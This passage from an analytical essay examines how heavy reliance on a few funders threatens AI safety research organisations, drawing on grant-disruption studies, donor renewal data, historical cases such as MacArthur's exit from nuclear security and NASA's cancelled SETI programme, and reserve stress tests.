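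Surveys suggest that the disruption spread well beyond the people whose grants ended. *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain Survey Evidence from 2025-2026* (2026) reports that 68.6% of the early-career astrobiologists surveyed said delayed or cancelled government funding was affecting their careers. Many students, postdocs and junior scientists were not planning to stay in academia or were unsure. Surveys like this are weak evidence of how many will leave. People hurt by the delays may have been more likely to respond, and "affected" could mean anything from worry to unemployment.

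In January and February 2025 American agencies began screening grants for words such as "diversity" and "climate crisis", and news outlets published lists of these words. By January 2026 the National Science Foundation had reportedly cancelled or suspended 1,996 grants. The best causal study of the period, *Science under Threat?* (Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer, 2026), examines whether economists had started to avoid the listed subjects. It uses 28,081 working papers from January 2020 to June 2026 to compare American universities that rely heavily on federal money with those that rely on it less, and with British universities.

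The share of papers using a listed word in connection with gender, race or the environment fell by 2.5 percentage points at the more dependent American universities relative to the less dependent ones. About half of this fall came from papers whose main question concerned one of those subjects, so economists changed their topics as well as their vocabulary. Because the fall also appeared in papers that did not acknowledge federal funding, Rohner and colleagues think self-censorship is a more likely cause than the loss of particular grants.

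They found no clear drop in the number of papers from the more dependent universities. That may be because economists need little equipment and few staff, and many have university salaries. The change in subjects is also less certain than the headline figure suggests. When they classified authors by their own university rather than by where most of their team worked, the estimate fell to 1.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

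### Why restored money may come too late

These studies fit a common sequence, though the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. A funding gap first affects the people whose monthly pay comes from the grant. The head of a laboratory can delay buying equipment, but can't ask a postdoc to go three months without pay. According to Babina and colleagues, an earlier version of the work on late NIH renewals found that staff, postdocs and graduate students started looking for jobs elsewhere.

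Junior researchers tend to leave first because their contracts end soon and they have little savings and no permanent post to return to. Some foreign researchers may also need a job to keep their visas, which might explain part of the emigration that Tham and colleagues found. The best researchers may leave earliest because they have the most offers.

Each departure takes away tacit knowledge, the skills and understanding that nobody has written down. A postdoc may know which measurements to distrust, why the team abandoned an earlier approach, or how to run a program that only two people have ever used. None of the employment studies measures this loss directly. A team that surveyed 941 investigators with terminated NIH grants has warned that even a temporary stop-work order can also damage relationships that may have taken years to build with the communities taking part in a study, according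 to CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026).

When the money returns, the laboratory has to recruit again. Suppose a postdoc leaves at the start of a two-month gap, hiring a replacement takes four months once funding resumes, and the newcomer needs six months to learn the project. The laboratory then goes a year without a fully productive person in that post, though the funder's records would show a two-month delay and no loss of money.

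The former postdoc, meanwhile, has a new job, perhaps in a new city, and has learned that the old employer's funding is unreliable. Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) quotes an NIH watchdog named Berg as saying that researchers could once count on the agency for clear deadlines and funding forecasts, but that this trust had mostly gone. Trust may return more slowly than money, because researchers considering a five-year project care about what the funder will do in the project's fourth year.

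### How often donors renew

Funding gaps matter less if they are rare. The best figures for American philanthropy come from *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science*, in which Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási traced grants in nonprofit tax filings from 2010 to 2019. They counted a funding relationship as continuing if the donor gave to the same recipient again.

| Relationship | Chance of another grant the next year |
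|---|---|
| All donors and recipients | 69% |
| Grants specifically for research | 64% |
| Donor has given two years running | over 80% |
| Donor has given for seven years | nearly 90% |

If donors had chosen recipients at random, only 8% of relationships would have continued. The least committed donors leave early, so those who remain after seven years are mostly the ones who were likely to stay from the start. Longer relationships therefore don't necessarily make donors more loyal. A multi-year grant paid in yearly instalments may also look like several decisions to renew.

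An organisation that depends on one donor is vulnerable even if that donor is 90% likely to stay each year. If the donor supplies 80% of the budget, the organisation has a 41% chance of losing that money within five years. Suppose instead that five donors each supplied a fifth of the budget and decided independently, each with a 10% chance of leaving each year. There would be a 41% chance of losing at least one of them in any single year, but only about a one in 2,000 chance of losing four or more, and with them at least 80% of the budget. The organisation with five donors would have many more small shortfalls but would rarely lose most of its budget at once, as long as its donors' fortunes and opinions didn't change together.

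Donors with many recipients also gave less consistently. More than half of those who supported a single scientific organisation gave to it every year from 2013 to 2019, while donors with a few dozen recipients gave every year to only about 20% of them. Coefficient has many more than a few dozen grantees. The typical donor also gave no more after seven years than at the start, so a growing organisation usually has to find the extra money elsewhere. AI safety has recently been an exception. For example, Coefficient more than doubled its support for Epoch AI.

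### What carries over to AI safety

An AI safety nonprofit that gets 80% of its money from one donor is much like a laboratory with a single R01. If the renewal is late, neither has a second large grant to pay its staff. An independent researcher living on one grant is even more exposed, with no colleagues to keep the project going or remember how it worked. The finding that junior people and single-grant teams suffer most therefore probably applies well to AI safety.

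Short grants make gaps more frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that every renewal has a 10% chance of arriving seriously late. A researcher on a five-year grant faces that risk once in five years. Over the same period, the chance of at least one serious delay is 41% with one-year grants (five renewals) and 65% with six-month grants (ten renewals). In AI safety, BlueDot funds new projects for six to twelve months, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund took more than five months to decide its 2026 main round. At that pace, a researcher with a six-month grant would have to apply for the next one almost as soon as the first began to avoid a gap.

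Many AI safety researchers also lack the financial protection that a university provides. A professor who loses a grant still has a salary, and a department can sometimes pay a postdoc for a few months or offer a student a teaching job. A nonprofit that loses a grant can pay its staff only from its reserves. After the cuts that Babina and colleagues studied, some researchers could move to another project in the same building, but an independent researcher would have to find a new employer or grant.

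A pause in funding should do less damage to AI safety research than to research that involves lab animals or patients, because much of it needs only a laptop, some code and rented computing power. A team can save its code and data and return to them later. Many projects take months, so they may be finished before a grant ends. Researchers are less protected than their projects, because they still have rent to pay during a gap. Delay can also set a project back. New models appear every few months, so a team that stops for half a year may have to repeat its tests on a newer one.

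AI safety differs most from biomedicine in the availability of company jobs. Biomedical trainees who lost their funding often ended up with lower pay or no job in the United States. An experienced AI safety researcher who loses funding may get a higher salary from an AI company and continue similar work there. This makes the damage harder to see, because tax records would show that the researcher's income rose. The field might lose little overall, but it would have one fewer independent researcher, and work that depends on independence, such as outside testing of the companies' models, would suffer most.

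The same jobs probably make independent teams harder to rebuild. A biology laboratory whose funding returns can often hire at its old salaries, but an AI safety nonprofit would have to win senior researchers back from employers that pay much more. A student with one unfinished project, by contrast, is unlikely to have an offer from Anthropic and may leave AI safety altogether, as Korbinian Kettnaker had to leave his doctorate.

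Jacob and Lefgren's optimistic result applies only if researchers can find another funder. That is often realistic for one person seeking $40,000, because several small funds make grants of that size, but not if the largest funder cuts back. If Coefficient had reduced its 2025 giving by 40%, the threshold that Babina and colleagues used for a sudden cut, the loss would have been about $164 million. The other grantmakers listed for that year would together have had to more than double their giving to replace it.

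Companies might fill part of such a gap. In the fields Babina and colleagues studied, private funding rose, but researchers' total funding still fell by 14%, and less of the work was basic research. An AI safety researcher who turned to companies for money would similarly have reason to choose subjects with commercial uses, such as making models more reliable, over agent foundations. Donors may also treat company money as a reason to leave. When the Pentagon's research agency cut its budget for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, one of the reasons it gave was that companies were paying for more of the research.

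## Other young fields that relied on few funders

Studies of payrolls and publications follow researchers for a few years after they lose funding. A field's history covers a longer period and can show who eventually replaced a lost funder. Nuclear security research, artificial intelligence, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence and molecular biology all relied heavily on one or two funders at some point. For each field, the main questions are what share of the money the main funder gave, why it left or stayed, how much notice it gave, what the field lost and who replaced the money.

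### Nuclear security after the MacArthur Foundation

Nuclear security is the closest parallel to AI safety, although it is a much older field. Think tanks, universities and campaign groups study how to prevent nuclear war and the spread of nuclear weapons. Like AI safety nonprofits, they work on a catastrophic risk from technology that others control, and they depend on a handful of foundations.

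The MacArthur Foundation, a large endowed foundation in Chicago, set up its programme on international peace and security in 1984. It later made nuclear security one of its four "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited programmes. The nuclear security programme gave $130.2 million to 94 organisations, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*.

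Estimates of MacArthur's share of the field's private funding range from about a third to just over half. The lowest comes from *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022), which used data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. Longview Philanthropy cited two higher estimates while deciding whether to enter the field.

| Estimate | Field's private funding | MacArthur's part | Share |
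|---|---|---|---|
| Toma, typical year | $47 million | $15 million | 32% |
| Peace and Security Funding Index, 2018 | $51.9 million | $28 million | 54% |
| ORS Impact, MacArthur's evaluators | $81 million | $36 million | 45% |

The lowest estimate, about $17 million a year, is probably the best guide to a typical year. It averages the roughly $100 million that MacArthur gave the field between 2015 and 2020, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The $28 million for 2018 may include multi-year grants recorded in full that year, and the $81 million may cover more than one year.

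#### Why MacArthur left

MacArthur's Big Bet aimed to end the production of weapons-usable material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran, which made an agreement to do this less likely. MacArthur's consultants at ORS Impact studied the strategy in 2019 and 2020 and saw no clear "line of sight" to its goals in the time available (Gienapp, Chew and colleagues, 2020, *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*).

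The consultants had warned against treating this as a judgment of the grantees or the wider field. MacArthur could have kept funding nuclear security with a more modest goal but decided to leave. Daryl Kimball, who runs the Arms Control Association, told Inside Philanthropy that governments and experts had been working on the same problem since the 1960s, and that expecting a breakthrough in five to ten years could be unrealistic.

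Staff changes may also have contributed. John Palfrey became MacArthur's president in 2019, and Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme, left in 2020 to run another funder, the Ploughshares Fund, so the programme may have had no senior advocate inside the foundation when its future was in doubt. Grantees have little control over such departures, even when their work is successful.

#### Three years of final grants

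MacArthur told its grantees in February 2021 and planned to make its last payments in 2023. That gave them nearly three years to prepare, though John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, remembered hearing the news in late spring. He told Inside Philanthropy that he had not expected it and that, as far as he knew, nobody else in the field had either.

The foundation committed about $30 million to a final programme, which it called a capstone. This came to about $10 million a year, compared with the $17 million it had been giving. The evaluation covered nearly $26 million of it:

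| Purpose | Amount | Grantees |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible support for established organisations | $12.8 million | 10 |
| Bringing new people and organisations into the field | $5.5 million | 13 |
| Research questioning nuclear deterrence | $4.3 million | 5 |
| Security risks from expanding nuclear power | $3.1 million | 5 |

Half of this money went to work that MacArthur wanted to start or expand as it was leaving. Deterrence research had only about two years of funding, which the evaluators thought was too little time to produce much rigorous scholarship. Established organisations gained more from the capstone because they could spend the money on salaries or on looking for new donors.

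Nearly half of the ten established organisations found at least some replacement money during the capstone. Most of the ten still worried about whether they could continue as before, and a couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis. A couple of others felt confident. These findings come from interviews that ended in July 2024, so they can't show how the organisations fared after spending their last grants.

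#### What the field lost

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation is one of the few grantees whose direct loss is public. In *'A big blow'*, Tierney (2021) said it was losing $335,000 a year, or 28% of its budget of about $1.2 million. He called MacArthur's decision "misguided and short-sighted" and asked supporters to give more. By early 2024 he was describing the centre as very stable, and it was still publishing in November 2026.

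Others lost less or had larger reserves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the field's biggest organisations, spent $19.5 million in 2022 and took in $14 million, but it had net assets of $79 million, enough to cover a deficit of that size for about 14 years. Toma was more worried about smaller grantees that had few other major funders.

MacArthur's exit doesn't explain every later closure. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a large American environmental group, shut down its nuclear programme in 2023 and laid off its leading nuclear lawyer. The Las Vegas Sun (2023) attributed this to a change in what donors to environmental groups were supporting. In August 2025 Middlebury College's trustees voted to close the in-person programmes at its institute in Monterey, California, which houses a well-known centre for nonproliferation research. The centre itself is to continue, and nothing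 connects the decision to MacArthur.

Toma predicted in 2022, with "very high confidence", a massive and possibly irreversible loss of experts. The available evidence doesn't show whether this happened, because the evaluators collected people's impressions and did not count jobs. A few grantees told them that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. This fits the finding from American laboratories that funding gaps hurt junior people most. Part of the capstone was therefore paying to bring in new people while others like them were leaving.

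Some people saw the exit as an opportunity. Toma argued that funders sometimes keep a weak organisation alive for years on grants too small for it to succeed, and that a crisis could lead such groups to merge or close. Even if that is right, organisations with small reserves tend to run out of money first, and they may not be the ones doing the least useful work.

#### Who replaced MacArthur

Longview entered the field because of MacArthur's exit. It began considering grants in December 2021. Its first grant was $1.6 million to the Council on Strategic Risks, and it hired Carl Robichaud, who had run nuclear grantmaking at the Carnegie Corporation of New York. MacArthur's long notice made this fast response possible and meant that Longview's first grants could overlap with MacArthur's last.

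Toma expected Longview to give about $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of $5 million after 2023, or about 11% of the field's private funding. But Longview hadn't promised that amount. It had no fixed budget, and the $10 million was rough guidance for what it might give if its staff found enough good projects.

By April 2025 the nuclear risk field still had less money than its funders wanted. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which describes itself as the largest private funder, said that support for research and for training new experts had dwindled (*New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025). Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor together committed up to $10.2 million over two years. Robichaud told Axios that people might look back on this as the time when the field "was revitalized" (*Carnegie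 consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025).

The consortium's money is $5.1 million a year, almost exactly the gap Toma had forecast. But Carnegie and Longview already funded nuclear security, so some of this money may have replaced grants they would have made separately. The consortium's first open call drew nearly 500 applications, of which 12 won a total of $5.44 million, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* page puts the value of the promising proposals at over $68 million, more than twelve times the amount awarded.

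The new grants also differ from the ones they replaced. MacArthur often gave established groups flexible money over several years, and Tierney's centre didn't have to reapply annually. The consortium pays for particular projects. Axios had reported a likely minimum of $500,000, but nine of the 12 awards were smaller. Three of the projects concern space, one of the consortium's chosen subjects. A group that had relied on MacArthur for its rent and core staff would find it hard to replace that income with a $400,000 grant for a study of satellites, even if the totals matched.

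The field's funding also remains concentrated. Carnegie or Longview helped pay for all 12 projects. Longview is among the largest AI safety grantmakers, so a change in its donors' interests or wealth could now affect both fields.

MacArthur may return in some form. Palfrey said in early 2024 that he was confident the foundation would still work on peace and security, though with a different strategy.

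### Artificial intelligence in the 1970s and 1980s

British AI research in the early 1970s relied mainly on the Science Research Council, the public body that funded much of the country's university science. The largest group was at Edinburgh, where Donald Michie and his colleagues built Freddy, a robot that could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts. In 1972 the council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluid dynamics, to assess the field.

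Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. He approved of practical automation and of computer models of the brain. He thought little of the third kind, mostly building general-purpose robots, which researchers hoped would link the other two. The council published his report in 1973 with replies from AI researchers.

According to the usual account, the report caused Britain's first "AI winter", a period of little money and low confidence. Work on Freddy ended and the university broke up Michie's organisation, leaving him with a small research unit. Jim Howe, who later led AI at Edinburgh, blamed the report for a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade. The government then provided far more money through the Alvey programme, which began in 1983 partly in response to Japanese plans for advanced computers. The programme had a budget of about £350 million from government and industry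 for computing research, including AI.

Historians have questioned how much the report itself caused. Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), showed that the council had steered Lighthill before he began, and traced his criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Personal and scientific disputes also divided the Edinburgh group. If the council already doubted the group, the report may have given a public justification for cuts the council would have made anyway.

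DARPA, a Pentagon agency, was the main funder of AI in the United States. During the 1960s it gave a few laboratories, mostly at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, large sums with few conditions. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which required military research to have a direct relationship to a military function. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, pressed the AI laboratories to explain what their work would do for the armed forces.

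DARPA declined to fund a successor to its five-year programme on understanding speech, which cost about $15 million. By the time the programme ended in 1976, a Carnegie Mellon system called Harpy had met the original target and could recognise sentences drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. But the agency's managers now wanted systems that the military could use.

The historian Thomas Haigh disputes that this was a winter. In *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (2023), he argues that AI grew as an academic field during the 1970s, gaining researchers, courses and textbooks, even as the best-funded laboratories struggled. Other American agencies also funded some of the work, including the NIH, which supported a computing centre at Stanford for AI in medicine. On this view, the cuts hurt the few laboratories that had depended on DARPA, but are remembered as a general disaster because the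 leaders of those laboratories wrote or inspired much of the early historical writing about AI.

The decline of the late 1980s is harder to dispute. DARPA had returned to funding AI in 1983 with its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over ten years. Jacob Schwartz took charge of the agency's computing office in 1987 and cut its AI work heavily, as Alex Roland and Philip Shiman describe in *Strategic Computing* (2002). He doubted that expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, would lead to much. His decision had little to do with a shortage of money, and researchers could do little to prepare for a new manager with different opinions.

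Companies were losing interest at the same time. Many had found expert systems expensive to maintain, and cheaper general-purpose computers destroyed the market for the specialised machines that ran them. The field lost its main public funder and many of its commercial customers within a few years. Disappointment with the technology contributed to both losses, although the two sources of income had looked independent while the technology was popular.

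Researchers adapted by avoiding the name "artificial intelligence", joining companies, or moving to subjects such as speech recognition and machine learning. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began a programme led by Geoffrey Hinton on neural networks, a then unfashionable approach that today's leading AI systems use. Its grants were tiny compared with DARPA's, but they helped scattered researchers to meet and gave them reasons to continue.

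### The search for extraterrestrial intelligence

Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) mostly use radio telescopes to look for signals that natural objects would not produce. NASA became the field's dominant funder by paying for years of planning and equipment. Its full search, which began on October 12, 1992, combined a close look at about 1,000 nearby stars with a less sensitive survey of the whole sky.

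Congress ended NASA's SETI programme within a year. Senator Richard Bryan of Nevada proposed the cut in September 1993, joking that the search had failed to catch "a single little green fellow". The programme cost about $12 million a year, less than 0.1% of NASA's budget, so cutting it barely reduced the federal deficit. The historian Stephen Garber, in *Searching for Good Science* (1999), attributes the decision largely to politics. SETI was easy to ridicule, and few companies or voters had a financial interest in defending it.

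SETI researchers got only a few weeks' formal notice, but they had seen the danger for years. Senator William Proxmire had mocked the work in 1978 and got Congress to remove its funding in 1981. The astronomer Carl Sagan then persuaded him to drop his opposition, and the money returned. This may have encouraged NASA's researchers to think they could win the argument again.

Part of the search survived because an organisation outside NASA was ready to take it over. The SETI Institute, a California nonprofit founded in 1984, already employed many of the people involved. Bernard Oliver, a former head of research at Hewlett-Packard who had led NASA's SETI office, helped raise money from wealthy people in the technology industry, including William Hewlett, David Packard, Gordon Moore of Intel and Paul Allen of Microsoft. NASA lent the institute its equipment, and observations resumed in Australia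 in February 1995, about 16 months after the cancellation.

The new search, Project Phoenix, cost roughly $4–5 million a year and examined about 800 stars by 2004. The donors saved the part of the work that a small nonprofit could manage, but not the survey of the whole sky, which another NASA centre had run.

Private funding was also concentrated. Paul Allen gave at least $25 million to develop and build the Allen Telescope Array, a group of radio dishes in northern California that the SETI Institute shared with the University of California, Berkeley. The array was meant to have 350 dishes. The first 42 began operating in 2007, but it never reached its full size.

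Allen's gifts paid for construction, while the university depended mainly on federal and state grants to run the site. When both governments cut that support, the array stopped observing in April 2011. Running it cost about $1.5 million a year, and the SETI research another $1 million. A public appeal raised just over $200,000 from more than 2,000 people, enough for about a month. The appeal nevertheless attracted attention, and observations restarted that December with additional money from the US Air Force, which was interested in using the array to track objects in orbit. SRI International, a research company, took over running the site in 2012.

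In 2015 the investor Yuri Milner promised $100 million over ten years for Breakthrough Listen. In 2023 the SETI Institute announced a $200 million gift from the estate of Franklin Antonio, a co-founder of the chipmaker Qualcomm, who had already paid to improve the array. SETI eventually had far more money than it had under NASA, but this took more than 20 years, and the field still relied on a few fortunes from technology companies.

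### Molecular biology and the Rockefeller Foundation

Molecular biology explains living things through the structure and behaviour of their molecules. The Rockefeller Foundation began supporting this approach before it had a name. Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran the foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 to 1955, wanted to apply the methods of physics and chemistry to biology. He introduced the term "molecular biology" in the foundation's report for 1938.

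No reliable figure exists for the Rockefeller Foundation's share of funding for molecular biology, partly because the field's boundaries were still unclear. Universities usually paid professors' salaries and provided buildings. The foundation paid for assistants, equipment and fellowships, which had few other sources of funding before the Second World War. Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), put the foundation's spending on molecular biology in the United States at about $25 million between 1932 and 1959.

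Weaver spent much of his time visiting laboratories and finding people whose work suited his plan. He supported the chemist Linus Pauling at the California Institute of Technology for many years, as Pauling moved from studying minerals to proteins. In 1948 the foundation gave Pauling and the geneticist George Beadle $700,000 over seven years. The foundation also made shorter grants, and its trustees reviewed the whole programme in 1934, so researchers had no guarantee of continued funding, but they dealt with Weaver for more than two decades.

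Governments took over the funding of molecular biology as the field grew. In Britain, Rockefeller money had supported Max Perutz's studies of haemoglobin at Cambridge from 1939. The Medical Research Council, a public funder, gave him a permanent unit in 1947. James Watson and Francis Crick were working in that unit when they found the structure of DNA in 1953. In the United States, the NIH's budget rose from about $3 million in 1945 to about $400 million in 1960. The Rockefeller Foundation could then turn towards agriculture without leaving molecular biologists short of money.

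The foundation didn't plan that expansion. The war had convinced many politicians that science was worth large amounts of public money, and medical research was especially popular. But the foundation had made sure that trained people, working laboratories and promising results existed when the public money came.

Historians disagree about how much Weaver shaped the science. Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation exaggerated its own role, and that its policy gave physicists, chemists and their instruments too much power over biology. She gave the example of a group around the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham. The foundation did not fully back the group's plans for an institute combining embryology with mathematics and physics. Robert Olby and others replied that Weaver often followed researchers' own interests, and that his support for people such as Pauling was valuable.

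Robert Kohler's *Partners in Science* (1991) described Weaver and his grantees as partners who negotiated what to study. Kay thought the foundation had a stronger influence on the research. She linked the programme to the foundation's wider hope of understanding and controlling human behaviour, and argued that its money favoured large cooperative projects and the study of proteins over other ways of doing biology.

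These accounts are partly compatible. A funder can shape a field without giving orders, by deciding which willing researchers can afford an assistant. But the result also depended on discoveries that Weaver could not have chosen in advance. For years he and many of his grantees expected proteins to explain heredity, but the answer turned out to be DNA. The programme could survive that mistake because it had supported general methods that worked on both proteins and DNA, such as using X-rays to find the structure of molecules.

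Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for early molecular biology had received Rockefeller money at some point. This is limited evidence for Weaver's methods, because he looked for outstanding researchers, and some of them would probably have done well with less help.

### How the fields compare

| Field and shock | Main funder's share | Why it left or stayed | Notice | What was lost | Who replaced it |
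|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security, 2021 | About 32–54% of private money | Its goal was out of reach; new leadership | Nearly 3 years | Flexible support; some junior staff | Longview and a consortium, partly |
| British AI, 1973 | Most public grants | Doubts about the research | Little | Robotics at Edinburgh | Government again, from 1983 |
| American AI, 1970s | Most money at leading laboratories | Demand for military uses | Varied by contract | Open-ended grants | Other agencies; later companies |
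| American AI, late 1980s | Large, alongside companies | New manager; disappointing results | Little | Many expert-systems projects | Companies and other agencies, gradually |
| SETI, 1993 | Nearly all American public money | Ridicule in Congress | Weeks | The survey of the whole sky | Technology donors |
| Molecular biology, 1930s–1950s | Large but unknown | Stayed for over 20 years | Not applicable | Possibly other approaches to biology | Governments |

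In these cases, the main funder left because opinions changed, often soon after a new person took charge, and not because it had run out of money. An AI safety organisation that worries only about the price of technology shares would therefore overlook the danger that was more common in this small group. The collapse of FTX was unusual because the donor's fortune vanished altogether.

Replacement funders were usually smaller at first or wanted to fund different work. Molecular biology is the one clear exception, where governments began funding the field before its main funder left. AI safety does not yet have an equivalent source of replacement funding.

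Each parallel has weaknesses. MacArthur has a permanent endowment and could return at any time, while Coefficient relies mainly on a living couple who plan to spend down their fortune. MacArthur also supplied a much smaller share of its field's money than Coefficient does, and gave longer notice than a bankrupt or suddenly disillusioned donor would. AI companies can hire people who lose their grants, an option nuclear researchers lack, but the nuclear case may still understate what would happen if Coefficient left AI safety.

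The AI laboratories of the 1970s were trying to build a technology, so a funder could reasonably ask whether it worked. Much AI safety research is meant to prevent harm, which makes success harder to demonstrate, so MacArthur's difficulty with its nuclear goals is a more relevant comparison. AI safety could also lose support if people came to think that the danger had passed or that nobody could do anything about it, a risk that earlier AI researchers did not face.

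SETI was a tiny field, and a 16-month delay mattered little to a search that might take centuries, but the same delay in AI safety could cover several generations of models. Molecular biology grew when a few thousand dollars could pay for an assistant and equipment. It also promised new medicines, while political support is less predictable for AI safety research that might lead a government to restrict a profitable industry.

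Another problem with these cases is that all four fields still exist and have historians, former grantees or institutions with a reason to record what happened. A field that disappeared after losing its main funder may have left only some old papers under a name that nobody searches for. If ten fields lost their main funder and four disappeared, someone who could find only the six survivors would conclude that every field recovers.

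Such comparisons miss cases like cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Heinz von Foerster's Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, one of the field's main American centres, relied on military grants. These became harder to get after the Mansfield Amendment, and the laboratory closed in the mid-1970s. Some of its ideas continued in other subjects, but cybernetics did not revive under its own name with ten times the funding. Histories of AI funding usually focus on MIT and Stanford, which survived the same policy change.

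The bias can also run the other way, because nobody writes about a crisis when a main funder leaves and others quietly replace it. Dramatic losses may therefore be over-represented among the fields that survived. Successes attract attention too. People looking for an example of patient funding usually choose the Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology, rather than its heavy spending on psychiatry from the 1930s, which had less celebrated results. Four cases picked partly because they make good stories can show how a field recovers or shrinks, but not how often either happens.

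## Ways to reduce dependence and what they cost

An AI safety organisation can prepare for the loss of a funder, though it can't stop one from going bankrupt or losing interest. Funders can help by promising money for longer, giving more notice before they end support, or sharing the cost with other donors. Most of these measures use money or staff time that could otherwise go to research, so it matters how much protection each one provides.

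### A stress test

Suppose an organisation spends $10 million a year, gets 70% of that from one funder and has $4 million in reserves. If that funder leaves and the others stay, the organisation is short by $7 million a year, and its reserves would last about seven months (12 × 4 ÷ 7). If the funder had supplied 40%, they would last 12 months. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

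| Case | Runway if the lost funder gave 70% | Runway if it gave 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $4 million in reserves, no notice | 6.9 months | 12 months |
| Reserves of $2 million | 3.4 months | 6 months |
| Reserves of $8 million | 13.7 months | 24 months |
| Six months' notice, with payments continuing | 12.9 months | 18 months |
| Immediate 20% cut in costs | 9.6 months | 24 months |
| Budget had doubled on the main funder's money | 2.8 months | 3.4 months |

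Cutting costs closes a larger share of the funding gap for the less dependent organisation. A cut of $2 million a year closes half of a $4 million gap but only two-sevenths of a $7 million gap.

These figures assume the organisation can spend all its reserves, but it would need to keep some to pay for closing down. If severance pay and the remaining rent on its office would cost $1 million, it would have only $3 million for operations, which would last about five months instead of seven. The Survival and Flourishing Fund took slightly longer than that to decide its 2026 main round, so an organisation that applied there on the day it lost its main funder could run out of operating money before it got an answer.

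The last row of the table shows the danger of growing quickly on one large grant. Suppose the main funder offers another $10 million a year and the organisation spends all of it on new staff and computing. If the funder's share starts at 70%, it rises to 85%, and the runway falls from seven months to less than three. To keep a seven-month runway, the organisation would need $9.7 million in reserves, so it would have to save $5.7 million of the new money. If the funder's share starts at 40%, it rises to 70%.

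In September 2026, Coefficient Giving said it urges its strongest grantees to grow and to consider bigger computing budgets and higher salaries. It argued that money today is worth more than money in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan, and that a larger field could make better use of any new AI wealth. Epoch AI is using its three-year renewal to roughly triple its capacity. The argument is reasonable if AI is advancing quickly, but it depends on the present funder staying or the new donors arriving on time.

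Some organisations may hire before new funding arrives. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reported in November 2026 that nonprofits were preparing to expand. If the organisation in the example added $5 million a year in costs and found no new donor, its reserves would last less than ten months even if every existing funder stayed. If its main funder also left, the reserves would last four months.

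Having more funders doesn't remove this problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* presents the variety of FAR.AI's funders as a source of resilience. But FAR.AI also planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year of securing its 2025 commitments, and an organisation that doubles its costs needs about twice the reserves to survive losing the same share of its income.

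### Research on nonprofit income

In a 2019 meta-analysis of earlier studies, ChiaKo Hung and Mark Hager found that diversifying income, as nonprofit managers are often advised to do, brings only a small benefit on average. They explain why the studies disagree in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Is Diversification of Revenue Good for Nonprofit Financial Health*. Researchers have defined financial health as growth, stable income, assets, operating margin or survival, and have studied different kinds of nonprofits. They have found benefits in some, harm in others and sometimes no effect.

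According to Hung and Hager, a nonprofit with several sources of income can better survive the loss of one and is less bound by each funder's wishes. It also becomes better known, and well-connected nonprofits tend to last longer. But each new source requires its own skills and paperwork, and may at first cost more than it brings in. Existing donors may also give less because they think the nonprofit no longer needs them, an effect called crowd-out. An AI safety group that announces a $30 million grant could receive less from its smaller donors for the same reason.

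Investment theory suggests that diversification makes income steadier but lowers it on average. *The Impact of Revenue Diversification on Expected Revenue and Volatility* tested this on nonprofits and concluded that the trade-off "should not be taken for granted". *Revenue composition and financial health of nonprofit humanitarian and emergency health services* examined 11,335 nonprofits from 2003 to 2020 and found that diversification harmed their finances.

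Choi's dissertation research, using data from 2004 to 2012, found that diversification made nonprofits' income steadier in normal times but helped less during the Great Recession. This is the most worrying result for AI safety because several of the field's major donors may lose money in the same crash.

#### Types of income and numbers of funders

Most of this research measures how many types of income a nonprofit has, not how many funders. Researchers usually calculate the HHI from categories on American tax forms, such as donations, government grants and fees. Some use three categories and others as many as thirteen.

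A laboratory that gets a tenth of its budget from each of ten foundations has an HHI of 0.1 by funder but 1 by type of income, the same as a laboratory funded by a single foundation. Evidence that a second type of income does little good is therefore weak evidence about the value of a second foundation.

Some ways of reducing dependence cost more than others. A laboratory that already writes grant proposals can send much the same material to another foundation, but it would need to hire staff to sell a service or run a public appeal.

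*How Nonprofits Get Really Big* (Foster and Perreault, 2007) identified 144 American nonprofits, excluding hospitals and colleges, that were founded since 1970 and had reached $50 million in yearly revenue by 2003. Of the 110 with good financial data, about 90% had one dominant type of income, which supplied just over 90% of their money on average.

The Stanford Social Innovation Review published a repeat of the study in 2024, covering 297 nonprofits founded since 1990. Again, more than 90% had a dominant type of funding, which the new study defined as one that provided at least 60% of revenue.

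| Dominant type of income | 2007 study | 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 40% | 40% |
| Fees and other earned income | 33% | 30% |
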